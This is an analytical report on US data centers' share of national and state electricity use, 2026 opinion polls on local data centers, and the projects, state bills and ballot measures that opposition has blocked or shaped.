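IDCA's figure of 256 TWh is 174 TWh higher than the Harvard-led team's central estimate, mostly because it includes data centers that the team left out.

A small part of the gap between the percentages comes from using different national totals. If 82 TWh is 1.8% of US electricity, the total must be about 4,560 TWh, which is closer to US generation than to consumption. Berkeley Lab's figures imply US consumption of about 4,085 TWh in 2024, and EIA's total for 2025 is 4,195 TWh. Consumption over the study period, a third of which fell in 2025, would have been around 4,120 TWh, and 82 TWh is 2.0% of that.

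Berkeley Lab estimated that all US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, with 22% growth in 2025. The midpoint of the Harvard-led study period is four months later than the midpoint of 2024, so the comparable national total is about 205 TWh. That leaves 123 TWh for sites outside the study, which include buildings that rent space to many customers, data centers that companies run for themselves, office server rooms, and any hyperscale sites the team could not verify.

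The remaining 51 TWh is growth. Berkeley Lab's figures reach IDCA's level in about November 2025, a year after the midpoint of the study period.

| What the figure covers | Electricity per year | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 403 hyperscale sites, as published | 82 TWh | 1.8% |
| The same sites, divided by US consumption | 82 TWh | 2.0% |
| All data centers in the same period | 205 TWh | 5.0% |
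| All data centers a year later | 256 TWh | 6.1% |

The excluded data centers account for about 3.0 of the 4.3 percentage points between the two shares, a year's growth for 1.1 and the choice of national total for 0.2. The excluded sites would have used 137 TWh in the low scenario and 106 TWh in the high one.

This calculation uses Berkeley Lab's national total, so it can't confirm that total, only show that the 1.8% is compatible with it. A rough check is whether the excluded sites could plausibly use 123 TWh. According to Wisconsin Energy Institute, the 2,132 sites in the 2024 study were 78% of all US data centers, which implies about 2,730 in total. Excluding the 403 hyperscale sites leaves roughly 2,330, which would each have to draw 6 MW on average to use 123 TWh. That is about a quarter of the average for a hyperscale site and seems reasonable for a commercial data center. The true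 requirement is lower because office server rooms use some of the 123 TWh.

A longer list of facilities also gives a figure close to IDCA's. In *Climate Divide Data Centers*, Öko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, used a BloombergNEF dataset of about 6,700 data centers worldwide to estimate that US data centers used 247 TWh in 2025, or 5.9% of US electricity consumption. BloombergNEF's own estimate of the US share is also 5.9%, probably because both estimates use much the same list, so they should count as one piece of evidence.

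### Electricity shares by state

Data centers are spread unevenly across the country, which national totals don't show. Virginia, Oregon, Ohio and Iowa accounted for more than half of the electricity used by data centers in the Harvard-led study, and Virginia had 142 of the 403 sites.

In *Data centers' electricity use is soaring*, an article for the news site Grist, Aldern (2026) compared the study's estimates with the electricity sold in each state. Hyperscale sites used the equivalent of 10% or more of the electricity sold in at least four states. Fortune's reprint, *Data centers went from 3% of Oregon's power use to 23%* (2026), also gives the figures for Oregon, Virginia and Iowa.

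The calculation divides the estimated electricity use of the studied sites in a state by the retail sales that utilities there reported to EIA for 2024. The sales are measured, but the sites' use comes from the Harvard-led team's model, because utilities report sales for residential, commercial, industrial and transportation customers, with no separate category for data centers. The estimates and sales figures also cover slightly different periods.

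| State | Data centers included | Period | Share of electricity sales or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | Hyperscale sites in the study | 2024–25 | 18.6% |
| Oregon | All data centers | 2025 | About 23% |
| Virginia | Hyperscale sites in the study | 2024–25 | 15.5% |
| Virginia | Dominion Energy's data center customers | 2025 | 28% of Dominion's Virginia sales |
| Iowa | Hyperscale sites in the study | 2024–25 | 13.1% |

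Oregon has the best record of change over time. Terry Wirkkala of the consulting firm ECOnorthwest and João Ferreira of the University of Virginia analyzed the industry for a state advisory committee in *Understanding Oregon's Data Center Industry* (2026) and marked their findings as preliminary. According to Fortune, they put data centers' share of the state's electricity use at about 3% in 2015 and about 23% in 2025. They also associated data centers with about 96% of the growth in Oregon's electricity sales between 2020 and 2025.

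Data centers' share of electricity can rise because they use more or because everyone else uses less. The 96% suggests that Oregon's share rose almost entirely because data centers used more. If the state had used 100 units of electricity in 2015, 3 of them in data centers, and all other use had stayed at 97, data centers would have to use 29 units to reach 23% of the total. That is nearly ten times the starting amount, and it would raise the state's total by about a quarter.

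Only Virginia had more data center capacity than Oregon at the end of 2024, according to Sightline Institute's *A Climate Hawks Guide to Northwest Data Centers* (2025). The guide attributes this mainly to tax breaks and cheap renewable power.

The two Oregon shares agree fairly well. If the studied sites grew at the national rate of 22% a year, their share would have risen from 18.6% to about 21% by the middle of 2025. Smaller data centers could easily account for the remaining difference of two percentage points. However, neither share comes from statewide meter readings. Oregon still lacks complete, clear data on its data centers, according to the Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee's *DCAC Facilitator Meeting Summary* (2026).

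The gap is much wider in Virginia. Dominion, the state's largest electricity seller, estimated that data centers bought 28% of the electricity its Virginia subsidiary sold in 2025, almost twice the share for the studied sites. Dominion's estimate deserves more weight as a measure of total data center use, since a utility bills its customers and knows who its largest ones are. But it covers only Dominion's customers, so the share for the whole state could be higher or lower. EPRI estimated that data centers used more than a quarter of Virginia's electricity in 2023, according to EnergySage's *AI's power grab*.

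The figures for Virginia and Oregon could mean that the 6% estimate is too high. The studied sites account for about 55% of data center electricity use in Virginia and about 81% in Oregon. If the Virginia proportion held everywhere, all US data centers would have used only about 148 TWh in 2025, or 3.5% of the country's electricity. Berkeley Lab's estimate of 234 TWh can be right only if the 403 sites account for about 35% of data center electricity use nationally.

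The national proportion is probably lower than in Virginia or Oregon, because both states have attracted an unusual number of hyperscale sites. Texas, California and Illinois follow Virginia on EnergySage's list of the states where data centers use the most electricity, but none of the three is in the Harvard-led study's top four. This suggests that smaller or unverified sites do more of the computing there. That makes 35% believable, but the state figures alone don't establish it. The main evidence for a national share above 5% is still the counts of chips and capacity.

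### What the national average hides

EPRI estimated data centers' share of electricity consumption in 44 states for 2023, according to Quartz. EnergySage reported that 15 states accounted for 80% of the electricity data centers used nationwide.

Given that concentration, if the 15 states use half of the country's electricity and data centers use 6% nationally, data centers would use 9.6% of the electricity in those 15 states and 2.4% in the other 35. The country would be over IDCA's 5% threshold while most states were well under it.

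Growth in electricity sales also varies within states. In Oregon, commercial and industrial sales by cooperatives, which are utilities owned by their customers, appear to have risen 337% between 2014 and 2024, according to slides published by the Oregon Legislature. The same sales by investor-owned utilities, the private companies that serve most large cities, rose by only 11%. The slides don't separate data centers from other businesses, but a few very large new customers would produce growth this uneven. Households may share their utility with several hyperscale sites or none, depending on where in the state they are.

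Sales records show a similar pattern nationally. EIA found that commercial electricity demand grew mainly in a few states, such as Virginia, between 2019 and 2023, according to a Connecticut General Assembly research report (2025).

This unevenness is a problem for IDCA's 5% threshold. Data centers passed 5% of Oregon's electricity use long ago and now account for more than 20%, yet S&P Global (2026) wrote that the state had not become a center of public opposition, although attitudes there were turning more negative. If data centers' share of electricity did trigger opposition, the share in the state where people live and pay their bills would probably matter at least as much as the national share.

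The differences may grow. EPRI more recently projected that data centers will use up to 59% of Virginia's electricity in 2030, according to Energy Central's *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*.

Even when data centers account for a high share of a state's electricity sales, some of the generation and pollution may be in other states. The Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee heard that Oregon belongs to an interconnected regional grid and relies on transmission lines to import power.

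### Electricity missing from both kinds of data

Retail sales leave out power that a data center generates for itself, and so does the Harvard-led study, according to Slashdot. Öko-Institut found no reliable data on how much on-site power data centers use.

The IEA forecasts 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power at data centers by 2030, which would generate 92 to 166 TWh a year if the plants ran at 70% of capacity. Data centers' electricity use in a state could then grow rapidly while their share of utility sales stayed almost flat. BloombergNEF estimated that on-site generation would raise total US emissions by 10% if developers built every proposed project, though many proposed projects are never built.

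Both methods also miss small server rooms, because these share a meter with the rest of the building and satellites can't see inside. Neither method can separate AI from other computing. Not all of the 403 sites run AI, and meters don't record what the electricity is used for.

States have begun to collect some of the missing information. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Data centers and their energy use trends in state capitals* describes a Texas law that requires companies applying for a grid connection to disclose their other applications in the state and their on-site backup generators. An Iowa law requires data centers to report each year how much electricity they buy and how much fuel they use for backup power. Iowa's reports could eventually provide a direct check on the 13.1% estimate. But both laws focus on backup generators, which normally run only during outages and tests,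 and neither description mentions gas plants that supply a site all year.

Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley wrote to EIA in March 2026 that without such data, policymakers, utilities and communities were "operating in the dark". A permitting bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, would direct EIA to measure data centers' electricity use explicitly, Fortune reported. The Senate passed it on 19 November, according to Edwards, but it still needed House approval.

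## What opinion polls show about Americans' views

Opinion polls are the most direct measure of the public opposition that IDCA links to its 5% threshold. By the summer of 2026, 60% to 75% of Americans in several national polls opposed a data center in their own area, and opposition had grown quickly since the winter. Fewer objected to data centers in general. Pollsters asked about bills, water and neighborhoods, so the results can't show that people were reacting to data centers' share of national electricity use.

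### How views changed during 2026

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, has the best record of how Americans' views have changed because it asked two large samples the same questions. From 20 to 26 January, it surveyed 8,512 adults, with a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points (Pew Research Center, 2026). It asked how much they had heard or read about data centers, which it described as buildings full of computer equipment that powers streaming services, AI, online banking and other things. A quarter had heard a lot, half a little and a quarter nothing. Pew then asked everyone who had heard something whether data centers are "mostly good or bad" for each of five things.

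Pew surveyed another 10,548 adults from 20 July to 9 August. *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that negative answers had become more common on all five questions.

| Data centers are "mostly bad" for | January | August | August estimate from awareness alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 54% | 47% |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 50% | 46% |
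| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 49% | 36% |
| Local jobs | 15% | 24% | 18% |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% | 15% |

The last column is a rough estimate of how high each figure would have gone simply because more people had heard of data centers. In January, people who had heard a lot were more negative than people who had heard a little, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* (2026). On home energy costs, 67% of the first group and 42% of the second answered "mostly bad". By August, 35% of adults had heard a lot and 12% had heard nothing, Pogorelec (2026), in *Americans' views on data centers have turned more negative*, reported. That leaves about 53% who had heard a little. If neither group's views had changed, the August figure for home energy costs would have been:

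(35% × 67%) + (53% × 42%) = 46%

Greater awareness could therefore explain about 8 of the 12 points on energy costs, but only about 6 of the 19 points on quality of life. Many people who already knew about data centers seem to have changed their minds about quality of life. Both estimates assume that people who learned about data centers during the year think like those who already knew. If they learned from news about protests, they may be more negative.

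In Pew's January poll, 38% of all adults thought data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 50% in August. The January figure was also 50% among only those who had heard of data centers, but comparing that group with all adults in August would wrongly suggest that opinion had not changed.

In January, nearly half of adults gave no opinion on how data centers affect home energy costs, the effect that matters most to IDCA's argument (21% were not sure and another 25% had never heard of data centers). Just over half gave no opinion on local tax revenue. More people that month thought data centers were good for local jobs and tax revenue than thought they were bad, but by August the two sides were about even.

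Other polls found similar changes. Polls by Embold Research found that opposition to a local data center rose from 52% of registered voters in December 2025 to 70% in May 2026, according to Techstrong IT's *Survey* (2026). The May poll had 2,244 respondents. Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans' least favored development, poll finds* (2026) reported that many more people believed in July than in January that data centers raise electricity bills and deplete the water supply.

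The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research and the University of Chicago's energy institute interviewed 3,424 adults about AI from 7 to 24 July, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Labow (2026) reported the results in September in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI*. The share of adults who were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact rose from 41% in 2025 to 53% in 2026, and among those under 30 it rose from 38% to 60%. Most adults were at least somewhat concerned about data centers' effects on local electricity prices, water supply and power outages. Half expected data centers to be at least somewhat beneficial for jobs and technological progress.

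### General dislike, local objections and support for legal limits

Headlines about "opposition to data centers" often combine three views: dislike of data centers in general, objection to one nearby, and support for legal restrictions. The share of Americans who hold each view differs.

America Is All In (2026), a climate coalition, found that 43% of respondents supported building data centers in the US and 34% opposed it. When asked about their own community, 35% supported it and 44% opposed it. So at least 10% of respondents opposed building data centers in their community without opposing it nationally.

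Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) found that fewer than four in ten of the 2,702 registered voters polled in early April supported building data centers nationally. Even fewer supported building them in their own communities or near their homes.

Some Americans who do not oppose a data center near their home still support a moratorium, a temporary halt to new construction. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports a June poll by Milltown in which 38% would support a data center near their home and 34% would oppose one, while 49% supported a moratorium and 16% opposed it. At least 15% of respondents therefore supported a moratorium without opposing a data center near their home. Some of them may want time for better rules.

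In mid-July, the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asked 2,202 registered voters to choose among positions on data centers. The most popular, at 42%, was that data centers bring benefits but should disclose their energy use and follow stronger rules. Another 29% said the costs outweigh the benefits and communities should limit construction, 14% wanted communities to support construction, and 15% were not sure.

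Milltown's 49% and ARI's 29% are compatible. Milltown asked about a moratorium on its own, so people who would have preferred stricter rules could still support it. ARI made respondents choose between a moratorium and stricter rules. Its middle option was also easy to agree with because it combined benefits, disclosure and protection for residents.

Labow reported that most Americans, regardless of party, favor requiring data centers to pay for grid upgrades and use clean energy, and favor limiting the number of new ones. People in at least 38 jurisdictions later voted in the November midterms to limit or ban data centers, according to Hatfield's *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (2026).

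### Why two polls taken at the same time differed by 22 points

Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,000 adults by telephone from 2 to 18 March and asked whether they would favor or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence". It found that 71% were opposed, with a margin of error of 4 points. In a survey that ended the same month, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% opposed new data centers in their area. The center asked again from 16 June to 19 July, surveying 1,320 adult citizens. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports the results of both surveys.

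The most likely explanation for the gap is that Annenberg let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed a data center. Gallup offered two levels of support and two of opposition, but no neutral option.

| Answer | Gallup, March | Annenberg, February–March | Annenberg, June–July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose | 71% | 49% | 61% |
| Favor or support | 27% | 21% | 14% |
| Neither, or no opinion | 3% | About 30% | 25% |
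| Opposition among those who took a side | 72% | 70% | 81% |

Among people who took a side, the two spring polls had nearly the same results. Gallup's question seems to have led undecided people to choose a side, and they split much as everyone else did. The table also shows that the increase in opposition Annenberg found by the summer was real, because opposition grew among people who took a side as well as in the whole sample.

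Other differences may have affected the answers a little. Gallup's question mentioned AI and was part of a survey about the environment. Earlier in the interview, Gallup had asked people how much they worried about the environmental impact of AI data centers, which may have put that concern in their minds. By contrast, a YouGov (2026) question about data centers' effect on the country described them only as large facilities whose servers store and transmit data.

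Opposition can be high even when a poll offers a middle option. In June, the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked more than 3,200 adults a question close to Gallup's but included "no opinion" as an answer. About 65% still opposed a local data center, and fewer than one in five supported one. A middle option also can't explain why slightly more of Milltown's respondents supported a data center near their home than opposed one. At about the same time, an Economist/YouGov poll found 60% opposed and 24% in favor, according to *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* (Draeger, 2026). Milltown's poll is therefore probably an outlier on local opposition.

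The wording of a poll question is likely to matter more when people know little about the subject, because they may answer according to whatever the question mentions, such as AI, banking or a higher bill. In June, CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* reported that most Americans felt they didn't know a lot about data centers. Unfamiliarity added to their unease, but people tended not to favor a local data center however much they felt they knew.

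In a poll for the news organization POLITICO, support for a local data center halved when the question added $10 to monthly energy bills, according to E&E News' *What do people know about data centers*. When the increase was $25, 48% of those who had said they could support a project would oppose it. The University of Virginia's researchers asked people who did not support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, but 22% said they would need more than $1 million. Both questions were hypothetical, so the exact amounts mean little, but many people's views clearly depend on the terms.

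### The reasons people give

In a separate web survey in April, Gallup asked people to explain their views in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned data centers' use of resources, according to *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. America Is All In asked people to choose their top three concerns from a list. In the table, Gallup's 15% figure for utility bills comes from Pluribus News, and its 14% figure for negative views of AI comes from The Washington Times (2026).

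| Concern | Opponents who mentioned it unprompted (Gallup) | People who ranked it in their top three (America Is All In) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of life, including traffic | About 20% | – |
| Water use | 18% | 27% |
| Energy use | 18% | – |
| Pollution, including noise | 16% | – |
| Higher utility bills | 15% | 38% |
| Negative views of AI | 14% | – |

Utility bills are the top concern about data centers when people choose from a list, but water and energy use come slightly ahead when people answer in their own words. Bills also came first in the *Polling Memo* from Climate Power, another climate advocacy group. Climate Power showed voters two concerns at a time and asked which was worse. When utility costs were one of the two, voters chose them 64% of the time. The figure for energy consumption was 59%.

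The two methods may measure different things, since people who don't think of their bills unprompted can still find them worrying when they see them on a list. Gallup's figures also cover only opponents, while the two advocacy groups' figures include supporters and undecided people. Water, bills and energy use are all major concerns, but the polls don't establish a firm order among them.

Noise is harder to rank because Gallup grouped it with air and water pollution. "Noise" was among the words opponents used most in the University of Virginia survey, but both Democrats and Republicans used "water" and "power" much more often.

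People cite jobs mainly as a reason to support data centers. Gallup found that 55% of people who favored a local data center mentioned job opportunities. But the share of adults who think data centers are bad for local jobs has risen in Pew's surveys, and some people also worry that the AI that data centers run will replace workers. In Annenberg's survey, far more people expected AI to harm employment than to help it.

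Distrust of AI probably explains some of the opposition but not its recent growth. Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to a local data center rose by 12 points, while the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country stayed about the same (42% in the spring and 39% in the summer). People who used AI often were much less pessimistic about it than people who never used it, but they were almost as likely to oppose a local data center (60% compared with 64%). The data centers themselves, or news about them, seem to have changed people's minds.

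### Party and distance

Democrats are more opposed than Republicans, but majorities of both parties object to a local data center in most polls. In Gallup's poll, 75% of Democrats, 74% of independents and 63% of Republicans were strongly or somewhat opposed. The gap between the parties was wider for strong opposition, at 56% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans. In Pew's August survey, 68% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said they would be uncomfortable with a new data center in their area. The share was 81% among liberal Democrats.

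POLITICO's July poll found a wider gap, with 53% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters opposing a data center within three miles of their home, compared with 33% of Donald Trump's voters, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*. *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) reported that views had become more polarized over six months.

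Pew's results only partly fit that account. The share of Republicans who thought data centers harmed nearby residents' quality of life rose from 24% to 42%, almost the same increase as among all adults. But *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that Democrats account for much of the growth in that concern. The partisan gap may be widening on the environment even as both parties grow more concerned about nearby residents' quality of life.

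Only 8% of the opponents in Milltown's poll knew of a data center near their home, so most of them must have based their opposition on what they had read, heard or seen elsewhere rather than on living near one.

The evidence on people who live near data centers or planned sites is more limited. Hatfield reported that 87% of existing data centers are in urban areas, but developers plan most new ones for rural areas. In March, Gallup found no meaningful difference in opposition between urban and rural residents. Pew later found that the share of rural residents who thought data centers were bad for the environment had risen from 32% to 50%. Miller (2026), in *Survey*, reported that a University of Illinois and Purdue University survey of about 1,000 people found rural residents more worried than others about electricity costs and farmland.

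Climate Power (2026) found lower support for local data centers in rural counties where they were already contentious. The poll can't show whether a nearby project turns people against data centers, since residents' opposition also makes a project contentious.

### What the polls can say about the 5% threshold

The main polls began too late to test whether opposition starts when data centers use 5% of US electricity. According to Berkeley Lab's figures, the share passed that level around the end of 2024. Pew and Gallup first asked about data centers in early 2026, so neither has results from before then. If a comparable poll from 2022 had found little opposition, that would be consistent with a threshold but would not prove one.

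Since then, opposition has risen much faster than data centers' share of US electricity. Annenberg found a 12-point increase in local opposition in about four months, while Berkeley Lab's projections imply that the electricity share rose by only about half a percentage point over a similar period. A small increase could have a large effect if it crossed a threshold, but the country had probably crossed IDCA's threshold more than a year earlier. Protests, news coverage and the approaching midterm elections could also have changed opinion that quickly.

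Gallup's results also suggest that worry about energy only partly explains the opposition. Opposition was 73% among people worried about the availability and affordability of energy and 65% among people who were not. The gap was much larger for worry about the environment, with opposition at 78% among the worried and 52% among the unworried.

Electricity could still influence opinion through its price. POLITICO's respondents reacted strongly to a hypothetical $10 increase in their monthly bill, which a household can notice without knowing anything about national consumption. Data centers' actual effect on bills is a separate question and may vary by utility.

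A better test would be to ask the same question over several years in states where data centers use very different shares of the electricity. National polls are too small for that, because a sample of 1,000 includes an average of 20 people per state. Even Gallup's regional results are imprecise. Gallup found 63% opposition in the West and 76% in the Midwest. Data centers use more than a fifth of Oregon's electricity, but Oregonians are a small part of the western sample, so their views could be quite different from the regional figure.

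## Blocked projects, ballot measures and laws

Opposition to data centers now affects what developers can build in some parts of the country. By one count, local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first three months of 2026, and on 3 November voters sided against data centers on 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The effect on the industry as a whole is more limited. Most of the measures apply to one town or one site, and Maine's governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide moratorium. Developers were still planning or building at least 1,500 data centers in early 2026.

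### How many projects opponents have stopped

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*, the most widely cited count, found that local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion between January and March. That was the most in any quarter since tracking began in 2023, according to Ars Technica's *$130 billion in data center projects blocked by protests* (2026). The tracker belongs to 10a Labs, an AI research firm, according to The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects*.

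The total for all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026). Data Center Watch describes the first quarter of 2026 as roughly matching that whole year, which is a slight overstatement, since $130 billion is 83% of $156 billion. But it is more than three times the 2025 quarterly average of $39 billion. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 over the same three months. The groups were spread across 49 states.

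Local disputes were already common enough to track in 2023, before data centers' share of US electricity passed 5%. The record quarter came after that, so the timing loosely fits IDCA's claim. It also fits the simpler explanation that developers were proposing far more projects for people to oppose.

Data Center Watch found that in some places rumors set off organized resistance before a developer had filed any plans. Its lead researcher, Miquel Vila, told Rogelberg that hearings are more heated in rural communities, where residents have little experience of large data centers, than in areas that already have many. Neither observation fits the idea that opposition begins when local data centers use a certain amount of electricity, because proposed data centers don't use any yet.

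Data Center Watch's public summary doesn't define "blocked" or "delayed", so its count could include both a council's final refusal and a hearing postponed by a month. The list of projects is in a longer report that Data Center Watch sells. Headline writers have often left out "delayed", which makes it seem that opponents blocked the full $130 billion.

It is also hard to determine why developers withdraw projects. The developer Natelli Investments withdrew its applications for a 250 MW data center in Wake County, North Carolina, after residents protested about water use, air quality and costs. The company instead cited zoning ordinance changes that had delayed construction. Either the protests or the delay could have been decisive, and residents may have influenced the zoning changes.

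The dollar totals depend on what developers announce, and a few very large projects can dominate them. The 75 projects average $1.7 billion each. In December 2025, the city council of Lewiston, Maine, unanimously rejected a $300 million data center in a downtown mill, six days after the city made the details public, according to Bangor Daily News' *The secretive plan for a Maine data center collapsed in 6 days* (2026). The investor Kevin O'Leary is backing a $100 billion project in Utah. Even a short delay to a project of that size would add an amount equal to 77% of the quarter's total, even if the developer later built all of it.

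Some of the announced projects would never have gone ahead anyway. Developers often apply in several places for a single data center, so a developer rejected in one town may already have an alternative. Totals from different dates also don't match well. In April 2026, Bangor Daily News cited $64 billion in blocked or delayed projects over the past two years, less than half of Data Center Watch's total for 2025 alone. The $64 billion figure is probably out of date.

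Hatfield reported that the United States had more than 3,000 operating data centers in February 2026 and at least 1,500 in development. If all 75 contested projects were among those in development, opponents affected about 5% of them in one quarter. At that pace, they would affect about a fifth in a year, which would be a serious obstacle for developers but would leave most projects unaffected.

### Other reasons projects run late

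Perhaps half of the data centers due to start operating in 2026 will miss their dates, according to the analytics firm Currence. In the Bloomberg opinion column *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance*, Denning (2026) names trouble getting electricity as a big reason and local resistance as another. Goldman Sachs also found that late openings are common.

These figures and Data Center Watch's measure different things. Opponents have the most influence early on, when a developer still needs rezoning and permits. A large data center due to open in 2026 would usually have passed that stage at least a year earlier, so this year's late openings are probably due more to problems with grid connections and equipment than to this year's protests. Most of the projects that residents stopped in early 2026 would have opened after 2026.

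Data Center Watch also names regulatory compliance, the availability of utility service and an aging grid as obstacles, according to Rogelberg. JPMorgan Chase expects more than $1 trillion of investment in the US grid over the next decade. The many developers that have never built a data center also face financial problems, and some of their projects would fail even without local opposition.

Power delays and local opposition can reinforce each other. A developer facing a long wait for power has less reason to fight a hostile council. A project that fails for both reasons could appear in both sets of figures, and adding them together would then count it twice.

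### Maine's moratorium bill

In April 2026 Maine's legislature became the first in the country to pass a moratorium on large data centers. The House approved it 79–62 and the Senate 21–13, according to JURIST's *Maine passes first moratorium on large data centers in US* (2026). The bill, L.D. 307, would have stopped towns and state agencies from issuing permits for data centers with a load of 20 MW or more until 1 November 2027. It would also have created a 13-member council to study where data centers should go and report by 1 February 2027.

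Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed the bill on 24 April. In her veto letter (Office of the Governor of Maine, 2026), she called a moratorium appropriate "given the impacts of massive data centers in other states". But she objected that the bill did not exempt a $550 million data center in Jay, a town whose paper mill closed in 2023. She wrote that she would have signed the bill with that exemption.

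According to the letter, the Jay project would create more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. It would reuse the mill's buildings, water supply and electrical equipment, which Mills argued would avoid harm to other electricity customers. The town, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce had written in support of it.

The developer encouraged some of that support, soliciting local letters to give Mills "cover" for the veto, according to emails reported in O'Connor (2026), *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills ‘cover’*. The letters may still have been sincere, since a town that has lost its mill has obvious reasons to want a new employer, but the solicitation makes them weaker evidence of how people in the region felt.

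The House had rejected the Jay exemption 115–29. Tom's Hardware's *Maine governor vetoes bill that bans large new data centers* noted that 115 votes would be more than enough to override a veto. But that vote was a poor guide to the override, because lawmakers who disliked the whole bill could also vote against the exemption and then side with the governor. On 29 April the House voted 72–65 in favor of overriding, 20 votes short of the 92 needed for two-thirds of the votes cast (Budion 2026, *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills’ veto*).

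Data Center Watch said Maine "came within one House vote" of a statewide ban, which doesn't match that result. It may have meant one more roll call in the House, or it may have confused the two chambers. The Piscataquis Observer reported the Senate result as 20–11 "to sustain the veto", but the Senate had originally passed the bill with 21 votes. If the 20 were votes to override, supporters fell one vote short in the Senate.

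Mills created the Maine Data Center Advisory Council by executive order to study data centers, and the order also requires the state's energy department to find ways to protect electricity customers from higher costs, according to the Office of the Governor's *Governor Mills Signs Executive Order to Establish Maine Data Center Advisory Council*. The council has 17 members, including representatives of state agencies, utilities and tribal nations. It first met on 3 June and must report by 29 January 2027, according to the Maine Department of Energy Resources' *Maine Data Center Advisory Council to Convene on June 3* (2026). That is three days before the research deadline in the vetoed bill, but the bill's pause will not take effect.

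On 9 November the owner of the mill in Jay applied to state regulators for permits that the moratorium would have blocked for another year. The next day the governor-elect, Hannah Pingree, said that Jay shouldn't be a "testing ground" for data centers (Valigra, 2026, *Hannah Pingree says Jay shouldn’t be data center ‘testing ground’*).

In early December, the Maine advisory council released a draft report for public comment that called for thorough protections on environmental, energy and economic issues (Budion, 2026, *In draft report, advisory council says Maine needs thorough protections*). Its recommendations, which are not yet law, would remove several incentives that developers often seek (Shepherd, 2026, *What Maine's proposed data center rules would do*).

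Mills justified accepting a pause by pointing to other states. Maine's lawmakers were trying to prevent a problem they had seen elsewhere, and their votes aren't evidence that data centers used any particular share of Maine's electricity.

### Other statewide proposals

Lawmakers across the country filed more than 300 data center bills in the first six weeks of 2026, Data Center Watch found. Members of both parties proposed statewide moratoriums, in a total of 14 states. Few of the proposals have become law. The table gives the status of the better-documented ones, based on Rogelberg's June article and *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026), a tracker from the lobbying firm Duane Morris Government Strategies.

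| State | Proposal | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Maine | No permits for data centers of 20 MW or more until November 2027 | Vetoed in April 2026; not in force |
| New York | One-year pause on permits for large data centers | Passed the legislature by mid-June 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Moratorium | Failed |
| South Carolina | Limits on tax incentives and subsidies | In committee in June 2026 |
| Ohio | Constitutional ban on data centers above 25 MW | Missed the 2026 ballot; backers are aiming for November 2027 |
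| Massachusetts | Two-thirds local vote, plus utility and water certifications, before any permit | Filed in August 2026; could reach voters in November 2028 |

New York's bill passed the legislature, as Maine's did, but Maine's did not take effect. In South Carolina, Republicans control the legislature and the governorship, and they are leading the bill there. Vila told Rogelberg that Republican opponents tend to argue about secrecy, property values, utility rates and the changing character of an area, while more Democrats object to environmental effects.

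The Ohio amendment needed 413,487 signatures by 1 July, and its backers didn't collect enough. If they succeed in 2027, the amendment would be a much larger restriction than any local ballot measure so far.

In Congress, the permitting bill that would have EIA measure data centers' electricity use was still waiting for House approval.

After the Maine veto, more communities turned to local ballot measures, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. These measures didn't need a governor's signature, and residents could often start the process themselves.

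### The ballot measures of 2026

The first vote was on 7 April in Port Washington, Wisconsin, a city of about 12,000 people. Katzenberger (2026), in *A ragtag Wisconsin group leads America’s first anti-data center referendum*, reported that it appeared to be the first municipal referendum against data centers in the United States, and at that point found at least four measures planned for the year. By December the count had reached 50, in 13 states. Voters had decided six before November, each time against data centers, and another 41 on 3 November. The remaining three, due in December, were two on financing data centers in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one on banning them in Mandan, North Dakota.

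In *Voters favored limiting data center development*, Bonatesta (2026) classified the November ballot measures on data centers for Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. Voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have allowed or supported them.

| Type of measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Approved |
| Partial ban, such as a ban on large sites only | 12 | Approved |
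| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved |
| Zoning rules | 2 | Approved |
| Voter approval for large projects | 2 | Approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Approved |
| Rezoning or other step toward a specific development | 6 | Rejected |
| Advisory question | 9 | All against data centers |
| Stricter review of large projects (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | Rejected |

Nine of the 40 results against data centers were only advice to officials. Another six refused permission for particular sites or terms, and the remaining 25 were new rules. The five full bans were in California, Florida and Ohio. The three moratoriums were all passed by towns in Maine, which had no statewide moratorium.

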